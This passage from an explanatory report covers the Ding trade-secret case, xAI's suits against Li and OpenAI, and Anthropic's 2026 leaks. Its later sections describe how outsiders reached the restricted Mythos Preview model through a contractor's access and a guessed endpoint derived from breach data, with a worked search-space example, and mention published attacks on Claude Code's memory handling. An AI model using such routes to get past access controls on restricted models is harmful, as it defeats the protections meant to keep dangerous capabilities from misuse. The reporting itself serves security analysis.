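Ding asked Chhabria to acquit him or order a new trial. On 29 June the judge refused both requests on the theft counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge's finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had uploaded the secrets to benefit himself and the company he was forming.

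The timing of the evidence weakened the espionage counts. Ding took the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but almost everything that connected him to the Chinese state came from September to December 2023. In those months he met a state-owned group in Shanghai that was interested in investing, listed state bodies as prospective customers, and applied to a government-backed talent programme, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from this what Ding had intended in April.

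Prosecutors gave two answers at a hearing in June, Courthouse News reported. Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. Molly Priedeman argued that the theft had continued until December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer, and that by then he clearly wanted state customers. The judge replied that the crime was complete in April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

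On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. Evidence that Ding's efforts were "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", a phrase in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, did not help the government's case that he was carrying out a plan. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) also points to the timing and to Ding's ineptitude.

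The ruling is narrower than the headlines made it sound. Grant Fondo, another of Ding's lawyers, told the judge that prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial about the December download. Other prosecutors have succeeded with similar charges. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in New York, upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage, rejecting his argument that the evidence was insufficient. Conspiracy is a crime of agreement, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant had the required intent at the moment of copying. Prosecutors did not charge Ding with conspiracy, and the charge might not have fitted because he did the copying alone.

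The government can appeal an acquittal that follows a guilty verdict because an appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial. Ding has also appealed, so the theft convictions are not final either.

### The sentence and the sanctions

MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. US sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses, and the lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing. They added that Chhabria had found that Ding never used the documents to build a product.

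On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentence may have been kept under a year for immigration reasons, since a theft sentence of a full year can make a foreign national far easier to deport. The judge also ordered him to pay Google about $189,000 in restitution, roughly a year of the base salary Rongshu had offered him.

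Reports of the fine differ. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. One figure probably has a missing or extra zero, and the court's written judgment would show which is correct.

On 19 October the State Department, acting without the court, imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, enacted in January 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) names them as Zhisuan; the investment company behind MiraclePlus; two of its funds; and a partnership that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law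 covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of US trade secrets, so the State Department did not need to prove any link to the Chinese government. It had first used the law in February, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

Four of the five entities belong to Ding's investor, MiraclePlus, which is awkward because prosecutors had said that he deceived it. When MiraclePlus asked him for references, prosecutors said, he named a Google vice-president he had never met, set up a false email account in that man's name, and replied from it himself. MiraclePlus did acquire 7% of Zhisuan, and the State Department may know things that did not come out at the trial. On the public evidence, though, the sanctions on MiraclePlus look harsher than those on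 Ding.

### What the prosecution made public, and when

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), the first in the case, described the Notes app, the PDFs, the personal account, the affidavit and the borrowed badge. A security team at another company could have read it in March 2024 and tested the same day whether its own software would notice a pasted document. If Google had announced in January 2024 only that a departing employee had taken confidential files and that it had reported him, the announcement would have been true but would have left out nearly everything useful.

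Some details came out only through trial witnesses. Linton explained why the pasting worked, Fuller described the call and how he had closed the case, and the intern said that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office. Unlike a company's press office, witnesses can be questioned by the other side and risk prosecution if they lie under oath. Google also could not withdraw the criminal case once it became embarrassing. A company that brings its own civil suit, as Elon Musk's xAI has over its trade secrets, can withdraw it.

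The prosecution itself delayed the news surprisingly little.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Ding's first upload to Google's discovery of the uploads (21 May 2022 to 29 December 2023) | 587 days |
| Google's discovery to the public indictment (29 December 2023 to 6 March 2024) | 68 days |

Google's failure to notice therefore accounts for 90% of the delay. The FBI used the remaining 68 days to seize Ding's devices and search his accounts. OpenAI, by comparison, kept quiet for 15 months after telling its staff. Linton explained the weakness in Google's filter in testimony in January 2026, 22 months after the indictment, and Google had presumably changed its defences by then.

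The public has general descriptions of the seven categories but not the 105 documents, because publishing them would have revealed the secrets. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether Novak or the MIT professor was right about the documents' value. Ding's lawyers argued that the government should have had to identify which portions of each document were secret, and the Justice Department replied that this misunderstood the law, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes former Google AI engineer Ding's new trial request* (2026).

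FBI agents interviewed Ding on the day of the search without reading him his rights, and Chhabria kept the interview out of the trial. Court documents still made parts of it public, including Ding's statement that he took notes of confidential material "only for my career".

A prosecution also depends on luck. If Ding had reached Beijing on 7 January, there would almost certainly have been no trial or testimony. Prosecutors could still have charged him, but they might have kept the indictment sealed in the hope of arresting him on a later trip.

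### Would it deter anyone?

The sentence is light compared with others for the same crime. Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving car project, got 18 months in 2020, a $95,000 fine and an order to repay more than $756,000, according to the Justice Department. Chenguang Gong got 46 months on a single count for taking missile-detection technology, the department announced. Gong's case is a poor comparison because his files had obvious military uses. Levandowski's is closer, but President Trump pardoned him before he had served any of his sentence.

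Prosecution has consequences besides prison. Armed agents broke down Ding's door, he spent two years awaiting trial, and he may lose his right to live in the United States. A well-paid engineer has a lot to lose from prosecution even if the prison sentence is short.

The chance of getting caught probably matters more for deterrence, and Ding's case would encourage a careful thief. He copied documents for nearly a year without anyone stopping him. Google found out after he appeared on stage in Beijing beside a slide about Google's computing platform. Someone who read the trial coverage might conclude that his mistake was the publicity. Nobody can count the engineers whom the same coverage deterred, so the overall effect is unknown.

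An employer that catches someone sending files to a personal account should search that person's whole history before accepting an explanation. Filters that recognise documents by their labels miss pasted text, so a company also needs to check content or watch for unusual numbers of uploads. Badge records are weak evidence that an employee was in the building.

### What officials claimed

After the verdict Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said that Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government". That went beyond even the jury's verdict. Chhabria had already ruled that prosecutors did not have to show any government involvement, so the jurors never had to decide whether there was some. The Justice Department's announcement also called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, which was true for 203 days.

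The Justice Department had been more accurate in March 2024, when it quoted Ismail Ramsey, then the US attorney in San Francisco, as saying that Ding was working to enrich himself and two Chinese companies. The judge later accepted most of that. Ramsey also said the theft had given Ding and the companies an unfair competitive advantage, but the trial did not support this. Prosecutors never showed that either company received the files, and Ding built nothing with them.

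Two months after the acquittal, China Money Network's report on the sanctions still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage. Hess (2026) wrote in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the theft was apparently meant to benefit Chinese firms, which fits the ruling much better.

The overstatement also harms people other than Ding. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that the Biden administration ended in 2022, prosecutors brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against US academics of Chinese origin, and rights groups objected. Chhabria raised the issue in April 2025, saying he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, Law360 reported. He did not dismiss the charges, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese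 descent off the jury.

The evidence against Ding on the theft counts was strong, and a thief of any nationality might have faced them. It is harder to argue that nationality played no part in the espionage counts, because they rested largely on a Chinese founder's efforts to find customers and money in China, where the state owns many of the large buyers. Boome told the jury that it was no crime to leave Google and start a company in China, or to want China to succeed. An engineer who does that without taking files still faces employers and investors who have read that Ding stole for Beijing.

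## xAI's lawsuits: disclosed by the company's own complaint

Google left the case against Ding to prosecutors, but a company that catches an employee taking secrets can also sue. The suit begins with a complaint, in which the company sets out what it believes happened and what it wants the judge to order. Anyone can read the complaint unless the judge seals it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025, four weeks after he left with a job waiting at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI too. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco took both cases. xAI won an emergency order against Li within five days, but the judge threw out the suit against OpenAI twice, the second time for good.

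A company suing over trade secrets risks having its claim dismissed if it describes them too vaguely, but rivals can read whatever it spells out in public filings. Companies therefore usually describe the taking in detail and the secrets in outline, and ask the judge to seal any document that has to be specific. US courts presume that filings are public, so the company has to justify sealing them. xAI's public complaint against Li contained little that needed sealing. It described the allegedly stolen material only as including "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT".

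### What xAI says Li did

Li finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok and had access to all of the company's technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares in the summer of 2025. On 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, he copied files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. xAI says he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on 28 July. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate stating he had returned everything.

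xAI found the upload on 11 August, in what it called a routine review of logs from its security software. The software evidently kept records that Li had not deleted. xAI wrote to him the same day, and he hired a criminal defence lawyer. By xAI's account, he admitted at meetings on 14 and 15 August, and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files and covered his tracks.

On 18 August Li signed an agreement that let investigators search his devices and accounts. xAI then discovered that he had not supplied the password for the most important account. He had changed that password on the day he received xAI's letter, and his lawyer replied that Li did not remember it.

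xAI had held off suing while Li seemed to be cooperating. If he had handed over the password, the public might never have heard of the loss. Other companies have the same reasons to settle such matters privately, so civil suits probably reveal only a fraction of the thefts that employers catch.

xAI took 17 days to notice the upload, against 587 for Google in Ding's case, and another 17 to go to court. Even so, it missed an easy chance to catch Li sooner. He worked for four more days after resigning, and a check of his recent uploads in that time would probably have found the files. xAI relied on his signed certificate instead, much as Google had relied on Ding's affidavit.

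### The emergency order

On 27 August, the day before xAI sued, the FBI searched Li's home, car, hotel room and person and took three phones and several computers. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer who followed both suits, drew on Li's court filings to report this in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. xAI had presumably gone to the FBI, though it did not mention this in its account of the events.

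On 2 September the judge granted a temporary restraining order, which a court can issue before hearing all the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that there would be one. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which the judge adapted from xAI's draft, Li had three business days to surrender his devices and online accounts for up to two weeks. An examiner could then find and delete xAI's files. Li also had to list every place he had kept them and help xAI reset any password he had forgotten.

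Li could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that its material was gone. xAI could not have imposed the same restriction through his employment contract, because California does not let employers forbid employees to join a rival.

The criminal investigation made the civil order harder to enforce. The Fifth Amendment to the US constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and a list of where Li had stored xAI's files would have been close to a confession. His lawyers argued that xAI had designed its questions to help the police. On 9 September the judge ruled that Li had to answer questions under oath but could refuse individual ones.

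The judge also let xAI start demanding evidence from other people and companies. This may have been more useful than questioning Li, since a cloud storage company cannot invoke his right to silence, and its logs might show whether anyone had downloaded the files.

The judge set a hearing for 2 December 2025 on whether to keep the restrictions in place during the case. Konduparty (2026) reported the following June that Li denied wrongdoing. No trial, settlement or criminal charges seem to have been publicly reported since then.

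### The suit against OpenAI

xAI filed its second suit on 24 September 2025. It claimed that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" to get at its secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). It also claimed that OpenAI had used high pay to entice Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal source code.

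OpenAI replied on 2 October in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), calling the suit an attempt to intimidate xAI staff who wanted to change jobs and disputing the accusations in detail.

| xAI's accusation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| A recruiter sent Li a link to cloud storage the day before he uploaded the code | The link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and Li uploaded the code to his own account |
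| Li gave away confidential information in an interview presentation on 13 July | The presentation never happened |
| Fraiture copied source code to his own device | By xAI's own account he had deleted it before he started at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's generous offers rewarded theft | AI researchers are expensive, and xAI had offered both men millions itself |
| A finance executive who moved to OpenAI had called xAI's data centre operations its "secret sauce" | He had said this about the data centre team, meaning the people |

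xAI filed a fuller complaint later in October. Tishler lists the secrets it now described, which included Grok's training and safety methods, the cabling, power and cooling of its data centres, and the prices it paid suppliers. xAI needed this detail to keep the suit alive, but it also told rivals where xAI thought it was ahead.

Despite the extra detail, the judge dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026, writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). California courts reject the theory, accepted in some US states, that an employee who moves to a similar job at a competitor will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. They require evidence that the new employer acquired, disclosed or used the secrets, because otherwise any company could stop its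 staff from leaving by pointing to what they know.

An employer can be responsible for what its staff do at work, but this did not help xAI either. Fraiture had deleted his copy before he joined OpenAI, and Li never started there because OpenAI withdrew his offer. Tishler points out that xAI's success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI, because keeping him out of the company removed the best argument that OpenAI had used what he took.

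xAI then asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence. The judge refused on 9 March, holding that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI filed a new version that month, and the judge dismissed it on 15 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports the reasoning. xAI had presented ordinary parts of hiring, such as asking Li about past projects and working out where he would fit, as ways of inducing theft. If the judge had accepted this, employers could have been liable whenever they asked candidates about their past work. This time xAI could not amend its complaint, so only an appeal could revive the suit.

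The case was dismissed before xAI had to prove anything, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had "failed to prove" its accusation. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling means that xAI's allegations, even if accurate, did not plausibly show misconduct by OpenAI. xAI had also been free to demand records from third parties since September and still could not point to a transfer after six months, which is mild evidence that Li gave OpenAI nothing.

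### How far to believe a complaint

xAI's account of Li's admissions deserves a fair amount of trust. Courts can penalise lawyers who make up facts in a complaint, and Li's own lawyer was at both meetings and could have contradicted a false version. The dates of his share sales, resignation and certificate are also easy to check. His denial of wrongdoing is not necessarily inconsistent with the admissions, since a person can accept that he copied files and still deny that they were trade secrets or that he meant any harm.

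The claims about value are much weaker. xAI wrote that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work, but it had a strong incentive to exaggerate because it had to persuade the judge that the secrets were valuable and that only an urgent order would protect them. Its description of its security as "industry leading" has the same problem, because xAI also had to show that it had protected the files reasonably well.

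Lawyers use the phrase "on information and belief" for things their client suspects but cannot vouch for. xAI used the phrase when alleging that the recruiter's link led to cloud storage and that Li had given an interview presentation. OpenAI later produced screenshots to show that the link was to a benefits packet. The screenshots are better evidence than a suspicion, though OpenAI chose which ones to produce.

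Statements outside court need even more caution. NTD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* quotes Musk's post on X that Li had accepted OpenAI's offer "and then uploaded our entire codebase". OpenAI says it made the offer on 28 July, three days after the upload. Musk's account would also have undermined xAI's second suit, in which the company argued that OpenAI held back the offer until Li had taken the code. NTD's headline was wrong too, since Li never joined OpenAI.

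### What the suits achieved

It is not publicly known whether xAI got its files back. Li had sole control of them for at least 17 days before xAI noticed, and an examiner can delete only the copies they can find. The order was still useful, because using any hidden copy would have put Li in contempt of court as well as in breach of his contract.

The suits put more pressure on individuals than on OpenAI. Li lost his new job, although Tishler's posts leave it unclear whether OpenAI withdrew the offer before or after the restraining order. Fraiture is now accused of theft in the public record. xAI also named several other people who had joined OpenAI, without claiming that they had taken anything, and OpenAI asked the judge to strike those passages. California law generally protects statements in court papers from defamation claims, so a company can use them to accuse people it would hesitate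 to name in a press release.

An engineer thinking of taking files from xAI would have learned from the lawsuits that the company checks its upload logs and is willing to sue. The suits might also have frightened engineers who only wanted to change jobs, which OpenAI said was the purpose. Outsiders can't measure either effect, but the final ruling should reassure honest engineers, since the judge treated the hiring as routine.

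Other developers learned less from xAI's complaint than from Ding's prosecution. xAI did not name its security software, explain why the software recorded the upload without stopping it, or describe the size and type of the files. A company that has to defend its security in court has little reason to disclose weaknesses in it.

The suits also showed how hard it is for a developer to prove that a rival has used its secrets. Tishler compares them with a 2019 case over self-driving cars, in which WeRide accused its former chief executive of taking code to a competitor. Ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, the competitor demonstrated technology that WeRide's expert testified nobody could have built in that time. The competitor also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The judge accepted this evidence as enough for a preliminary order.

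In another case, two programs shared the same bugs, which was evidence of copying. AI developers seldom have such clues. Their models improve every few months anyway, so a rival's improvement is weak evidence of theft, and a quirk in the code that trains a model is unlikely to show in the model's answers. If OpenAI had used xAI's methods, xAI would probably have needed OpenAI's internal records to find out, and it could not get those records without first having evidence.

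## Anthropic, 2026: exposures found by outsiders

xAI decided when to make its loss public and how to describe it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had no such choice in spring 2026. Over 26 days a journalist, a security researcher and an anonymous source revealed that it had lost control of draft announcements, the source code of its programming tool, and access to a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic does sometimes catch its own failures, as it did in July when it reviewed its safety tests, but outsiders brought all of these to light.

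### The unsecured drafts

On Thursday 26 March, Fortune told Anthropic that anyone could read unpublished files from its website. Anthropic closed off the files, and that evening *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) described them.

Anthropic kept the text, images and documents for its website in a content management system, software for publishing web pages. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. The site didn't link to unpublished drafts, but anyone who knew how to request them from the system could get them without logging in. Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to check, and he found close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published.

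Many of the exposed files were old banners and logos. Others described an unreleased model that Anthropic considered the most capable it had trained, and an invitation-only retreat in the UK for the heads of large European companies. One image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had played no part. It called the files early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That description fit the banners better than the drafts about the model, since Anthropic then had to confirm that it was testing a model it called a "step change", with much better performance in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) later gave the model's name as Mythos in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*.

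Investors seem to have taken the news seriously. Kilo, which makes a rival coding tool, reports in its timeline *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) that shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 7% and 6% on 27 March. Other factors may have contributed, but a model that is very good at hacking is an obvious worry for companies that sell protection against hackers.

Fortune handled the disclosure well by telling Anthropic first and publishing only once the files were no longer accessible, so its description of the fault did not help anyone read them. Nobody has said publicly whether someone else had found the files earlier. Pauwels could count the exposed files but could not see who had requested them. Anthropic might be able to tell from its server records, if it kept them.

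### A debugging file in Claude Code

Five days later, on 31 March, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software on the customer's computer. Anthropic distributes the tool through npm, a public registry where programmers download software packages.

Companies usually compress such code before they ship it, which strips out comments and replaces meaningful names with single letters. A *source map* is a file that links the compressed code to the original so that the company's programmers can trace faults. The new package contained a 59.8-megabyte source map, from which anyone could recover about 512,000 lines of Anthropic's code in some 1,900 files.

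Accounts of the cause differ slightly. *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026), by the security company Trend Micro, attributes the leak to a list of files to exclude from the package, which omitted source maps. Kilo cites a report that the likely cause was a bug in Bun, the software Anthropic used to build the package, which could produce source maps even when told not to. Both could be true, since a complete list would have kept the file out even if Bun had produced it by mistake. The Bun bug had been reported on 11 March, 20 days before the leak, and was still open. Anthropic had bought Bun in late 2025, so it could have fixed the bug itself.

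Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file within hours and, unlike Fortune, made it public immediately by posting a download link on X. Kilo counted more than 32 million views of the post, and Anthropic could no longer contain the code by withdrawing the package.

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. In a statement printed in IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026), it admitted that the release contained "some internal source code" but blamed a packaging mistake and said the leak was "not a security breach". It also said that no credentials or sensitive customer data had been exposed and that it was taking steps to avoid a repeat.

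The distinction is correct as far as it goes, since nobody broke in and the company leaked the code by mistake. Customers also learned what mattered most to them, that they did not need to change any passwords. But "some" understates what outsiders described as the tool's full source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), this was the second such leak of Claude Code in just over a year, which makes the promise of new measures less reassuring.

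Competitors could learn a lot from the files, which contained 44 switches for unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working in the background, and test results in which a newer model made more false claims than an older one. The code also showed that Anthropic tried to hinder distillation by adding descriptions of imaginary tools to its traffic, so that anyone who recorded the traffic as training data would get bad data. Such decoys are much less useful once copiers know what to filter out.

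The leak helped attackers less than its size suggests, because every customer already had the compressed program and a patient attacker could have worked through that. The readable version saved them time. It did not include the model's weights, and only about 1.6% of the code, some 8,000 lines, dealt directly with the AI model. The rest ran the tool around it.

Some people used the code to help. Straiker, a security company, published possible attacks on the way Claude Code manages its working memory, along with suggested fixes. A Reddit user claimed to have found and repaired a fault that was using up customers' paid allowance. Only Anthropic could change the version everyone used, so outsiders could do little more than make suggestions.

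### Takedowns and rewrites

Anthropic sent GitHub takedown notices, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories within hours, according to Kilo's timeline. That is about 20 times the 403 it disabled for Meta over the LLaMA script. The most popular copy of the code had already been copied 82,000 times.

The takedown removed too many repositories. GitHub reportedly restored most of them within hours, and openclaweco's *Anthropic's Tumultuous Week* describes the takedown as botched. GitHub's rule for large networks of copies, which it had also applied for Meta, probably contributed, because it can remove copies whose owners added nothing forbidden. A reader commenting on Kilo's timeline pointed out that someone had submitted the leaked code as a proposed change to Anthropic's public Claude Code project. That put innocent copies of the project in the same network as the leak.

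Even a precise notice would not have worked for long, because copies soon appeared on GitLawb, which has no central operator to receive a legal demand. On 1 April people could still find the code in several places.

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to convert the code from TypeScript to Python and published the result as claw-code. It received 50,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in about two hours. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, argued that the conversion did not violate copyright and that nobody could therefore have it removed.

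He may well have been wrong about the law. Copyright does not protect what a program does, so a programmer who has never seen the original may write another that does the same thing. Engineers call this a "clean-room" rewrite, the term IBTimes UK used for such projects. But an AI that converts leaked files line by line is working from the original, and US law gives the copyright owner control over translations. Whether claw-code was a translation or an independent work depends on how Jin used Codex, and no court has ruled on it.

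Anthropic's copyright claim would have a weakness in any such dispute. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that the tool wrote all of his recent contributions to it, and under current US case law, work that an AI produces without a human author gets no copyright. Anthropic would have to show which parts people had written or shaped. Its claim was still stronger than Meta's over LLaMA, because programs written by people clearly have copyright, while it is unsettled whether weights do.

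### Malware posing as the leak

Within 24 hours of the leak, criminals were offering fake copies of the source code. Trend Micro found GitHub pages advertising the leaked code with "unlocked enterprise features", some of them near the top of Google's search results for it. The download contained a program that installed two pieces of malware. Vidar steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the tokens that keep a browser logged in, and GhostSocks lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

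The same gang had probably been distributing the same malware since February under more than 25 other brand names, including GitHub Copilot and Bloomberg Terminal. Trend Micro's researchers wrote, "Threat actors did not need the source code itself. They needed the hype." Kilo cites a report that attackers also registered npm packages with names close to real ones, hoping to catch people trying to build the leaked program.

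The harm the leak added is hard to estimate. Trend Micro scanned 104 repositories created within a week of the leak using related keywords and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. It did not count victims, and it sells protection against this kind of attack. Without the leak, the gang would have used another popular name that week. The choice of bait may still have mattered, because people who look for leaked source code are mostly programmers, whose computers are more likely than most to hold keys to an employer's systems.

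The criminals were exploiting Shou's post and the headlines that followed, so it would have made no difference if Anthropic had stayed silent. By then the company could only warn people which download sources to avoid.

### A private group inside Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the exposed drafts, and published its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests. The company considered the model too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, under Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software first. Within two weeks Mozilla had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

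As with LLaMA and Miqu, the release was restricted, but Anthropic kept the weights on computers it controlled and let approved users send requests. An unapproved user who gained access could use the model for anything it did not refuse but could not download it, and Anthropic could end the access at any time.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. This person knew the group and may have been a member. According to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*, Bloomberg had also seen screenshots and a live demonstration.

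Anthropic responded the same day that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through the systems of one of its outside suppliers, but it did not confirm the access. It said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or of any activity beyond the supplier's. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* noted that Anthropic did not name the supplier.

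A week later, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that California's cybersecurity centre wrote for public agencies, reported a fuller answer from Anthropic, which said it had revoked the access and had no other access concerns. The bulletin put the number of people at three, citing press reports. Its details need some caution, because it gave the model's release date as 14 April, a week after the actual date.

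By all accounts the group did little harm with the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that they had used it continuously but not for cyberattacks. That claim, too, appears to come from the group's side. Anthropic could check it against its records of what they asked the model.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If 2,000 people each had the one-in-a-thousand chance used to illustrate the LLaMA leak, the chance of at least one breaking the terms would be about 86%. His point about numbers is sound, but the group came in through a contractor, and a list of 40 approved organisations does not include contractors.

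Lindner also said that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. The Center for AI Policy made a similar argument, with the same gap, after the OpenAI forum breach. This group succeeded because one member already worked inside the supplier's system. A state could place or recruit someone there too, but nobody has produced evidence that one did.

### What the Mercor breach gave the group

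The group reportedly guessed the model's internet address from information stolen from Mercor. Mercor recruits specialists to produce and check training data for AI developers, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025, according to Breached.company's *Mythos Inside*. Kyars (2026) recounts that Mercor has confirmed that an attack on LiteLLM affected it. LiteLLM is a free component that lets a program use models from many developers, and attackers had tampered with it, much as TeamPCP's worm later contaminated the packages that reached Mistral.

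Put in order, the reported chain runs as follows:

1. Attackers tampered with LiteLLM.
2. Mercor used LiteLLM, and the attackers got into its data.
3. The data included details of how Anthropic had named and located its models in the past.
4. On 7 April the group combined that pattern with the new model's name and guessed the address.
5. A member who worked for one of Anthropic's suppliers had the access needed to use it.

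Knowing a pattern can turn a hopeless search into a short one. Suppose that an address ends in eight random letters and digits. There are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possibilities, and nobody could try them all without attracting attention. Now suppose that the group knows the address always contains the model's name and a date. With ten likely versions of the name and 30 likely dates there are only

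10 × 30 = 300

possibilities, which a person could try in an afternoon. Anthropic has not published its real naming scheme, so the figures only show the kind of help the Mercor data could have given.

This is rare evidence that details exposed in one breach help with the next. Security staff usually have to assume this, because an intruder normally has no reason to explain where the idea came from. RAND's LinkedIn and Dropbox case is similar, but there the thieves reused a password, which gives access by itself. The Mercor material was the sort of thing a company would describe as harmless. A folder name is neither a credential nor customer data, and a breach notice would probably leave it out.

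The evidence is still thinner than the number of articles makes it look. Kyars calls the chain of sources "unusually clean" and lists reports by The Verge, TechRadar and others, but those reports lead back to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's account of the method came from people who could show that they had access more easily than they could show how they got it. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the part about Mercor.

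The material was also not enough by itself. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the unauthorized use mainly to the contractor's existing access, and the rest to ordinary internet research. If Anthropic's system had checked whether this contractor was allowed to use this model, a correct guess would have produced an error message. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* similarly criticizes Anthropic for relying on the supplier's environment where it needed technical controls.

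The earlier exposures may have helped the group a little. The drafts had revealed the name Mythos in March, and the Claude Code files linked several internal codenames to models. But Anthropic announced the name on the day the group got in, so the drafts gave at most a head start on one part of the guess. Nobody has reported that the group used them.

If Mercor had warned Anthropic before 7 April that thieves had its naming pattern, Anthropic could have prevented the last steps by giving the new model an unpredictable address, which would have taken almost no effort. No public account shows whether Mercor knew which of its customers' details were in the stolen data, or whether it told them.

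### The August Risk Report

On 14 August Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long. It introduced these reports in February to set out how dangerous it thinks its models are, what it does about the danger and what has gone wrong. The August report describes an incident that looks very much like the one in April. The Next Web and a security specialist's analysis on rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), give the details.

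| | April reports and statements | August Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A handful of people in a private online group, one of them a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling suppliers |
| How they got in | The contractor's access and a guess at the model's address | A flaw in a data-collection platform, through which they obtained a key |
| How long | From 7 April until at least 21 April | Several weeks, with Mythos Preview within reach for about two |
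| How Anthropic learned | Not stated | A tip from outside the company, in April |
| Response | Investigation, then access revoked | Containment within 90 minutes of learning of it, flaw closed the same day |
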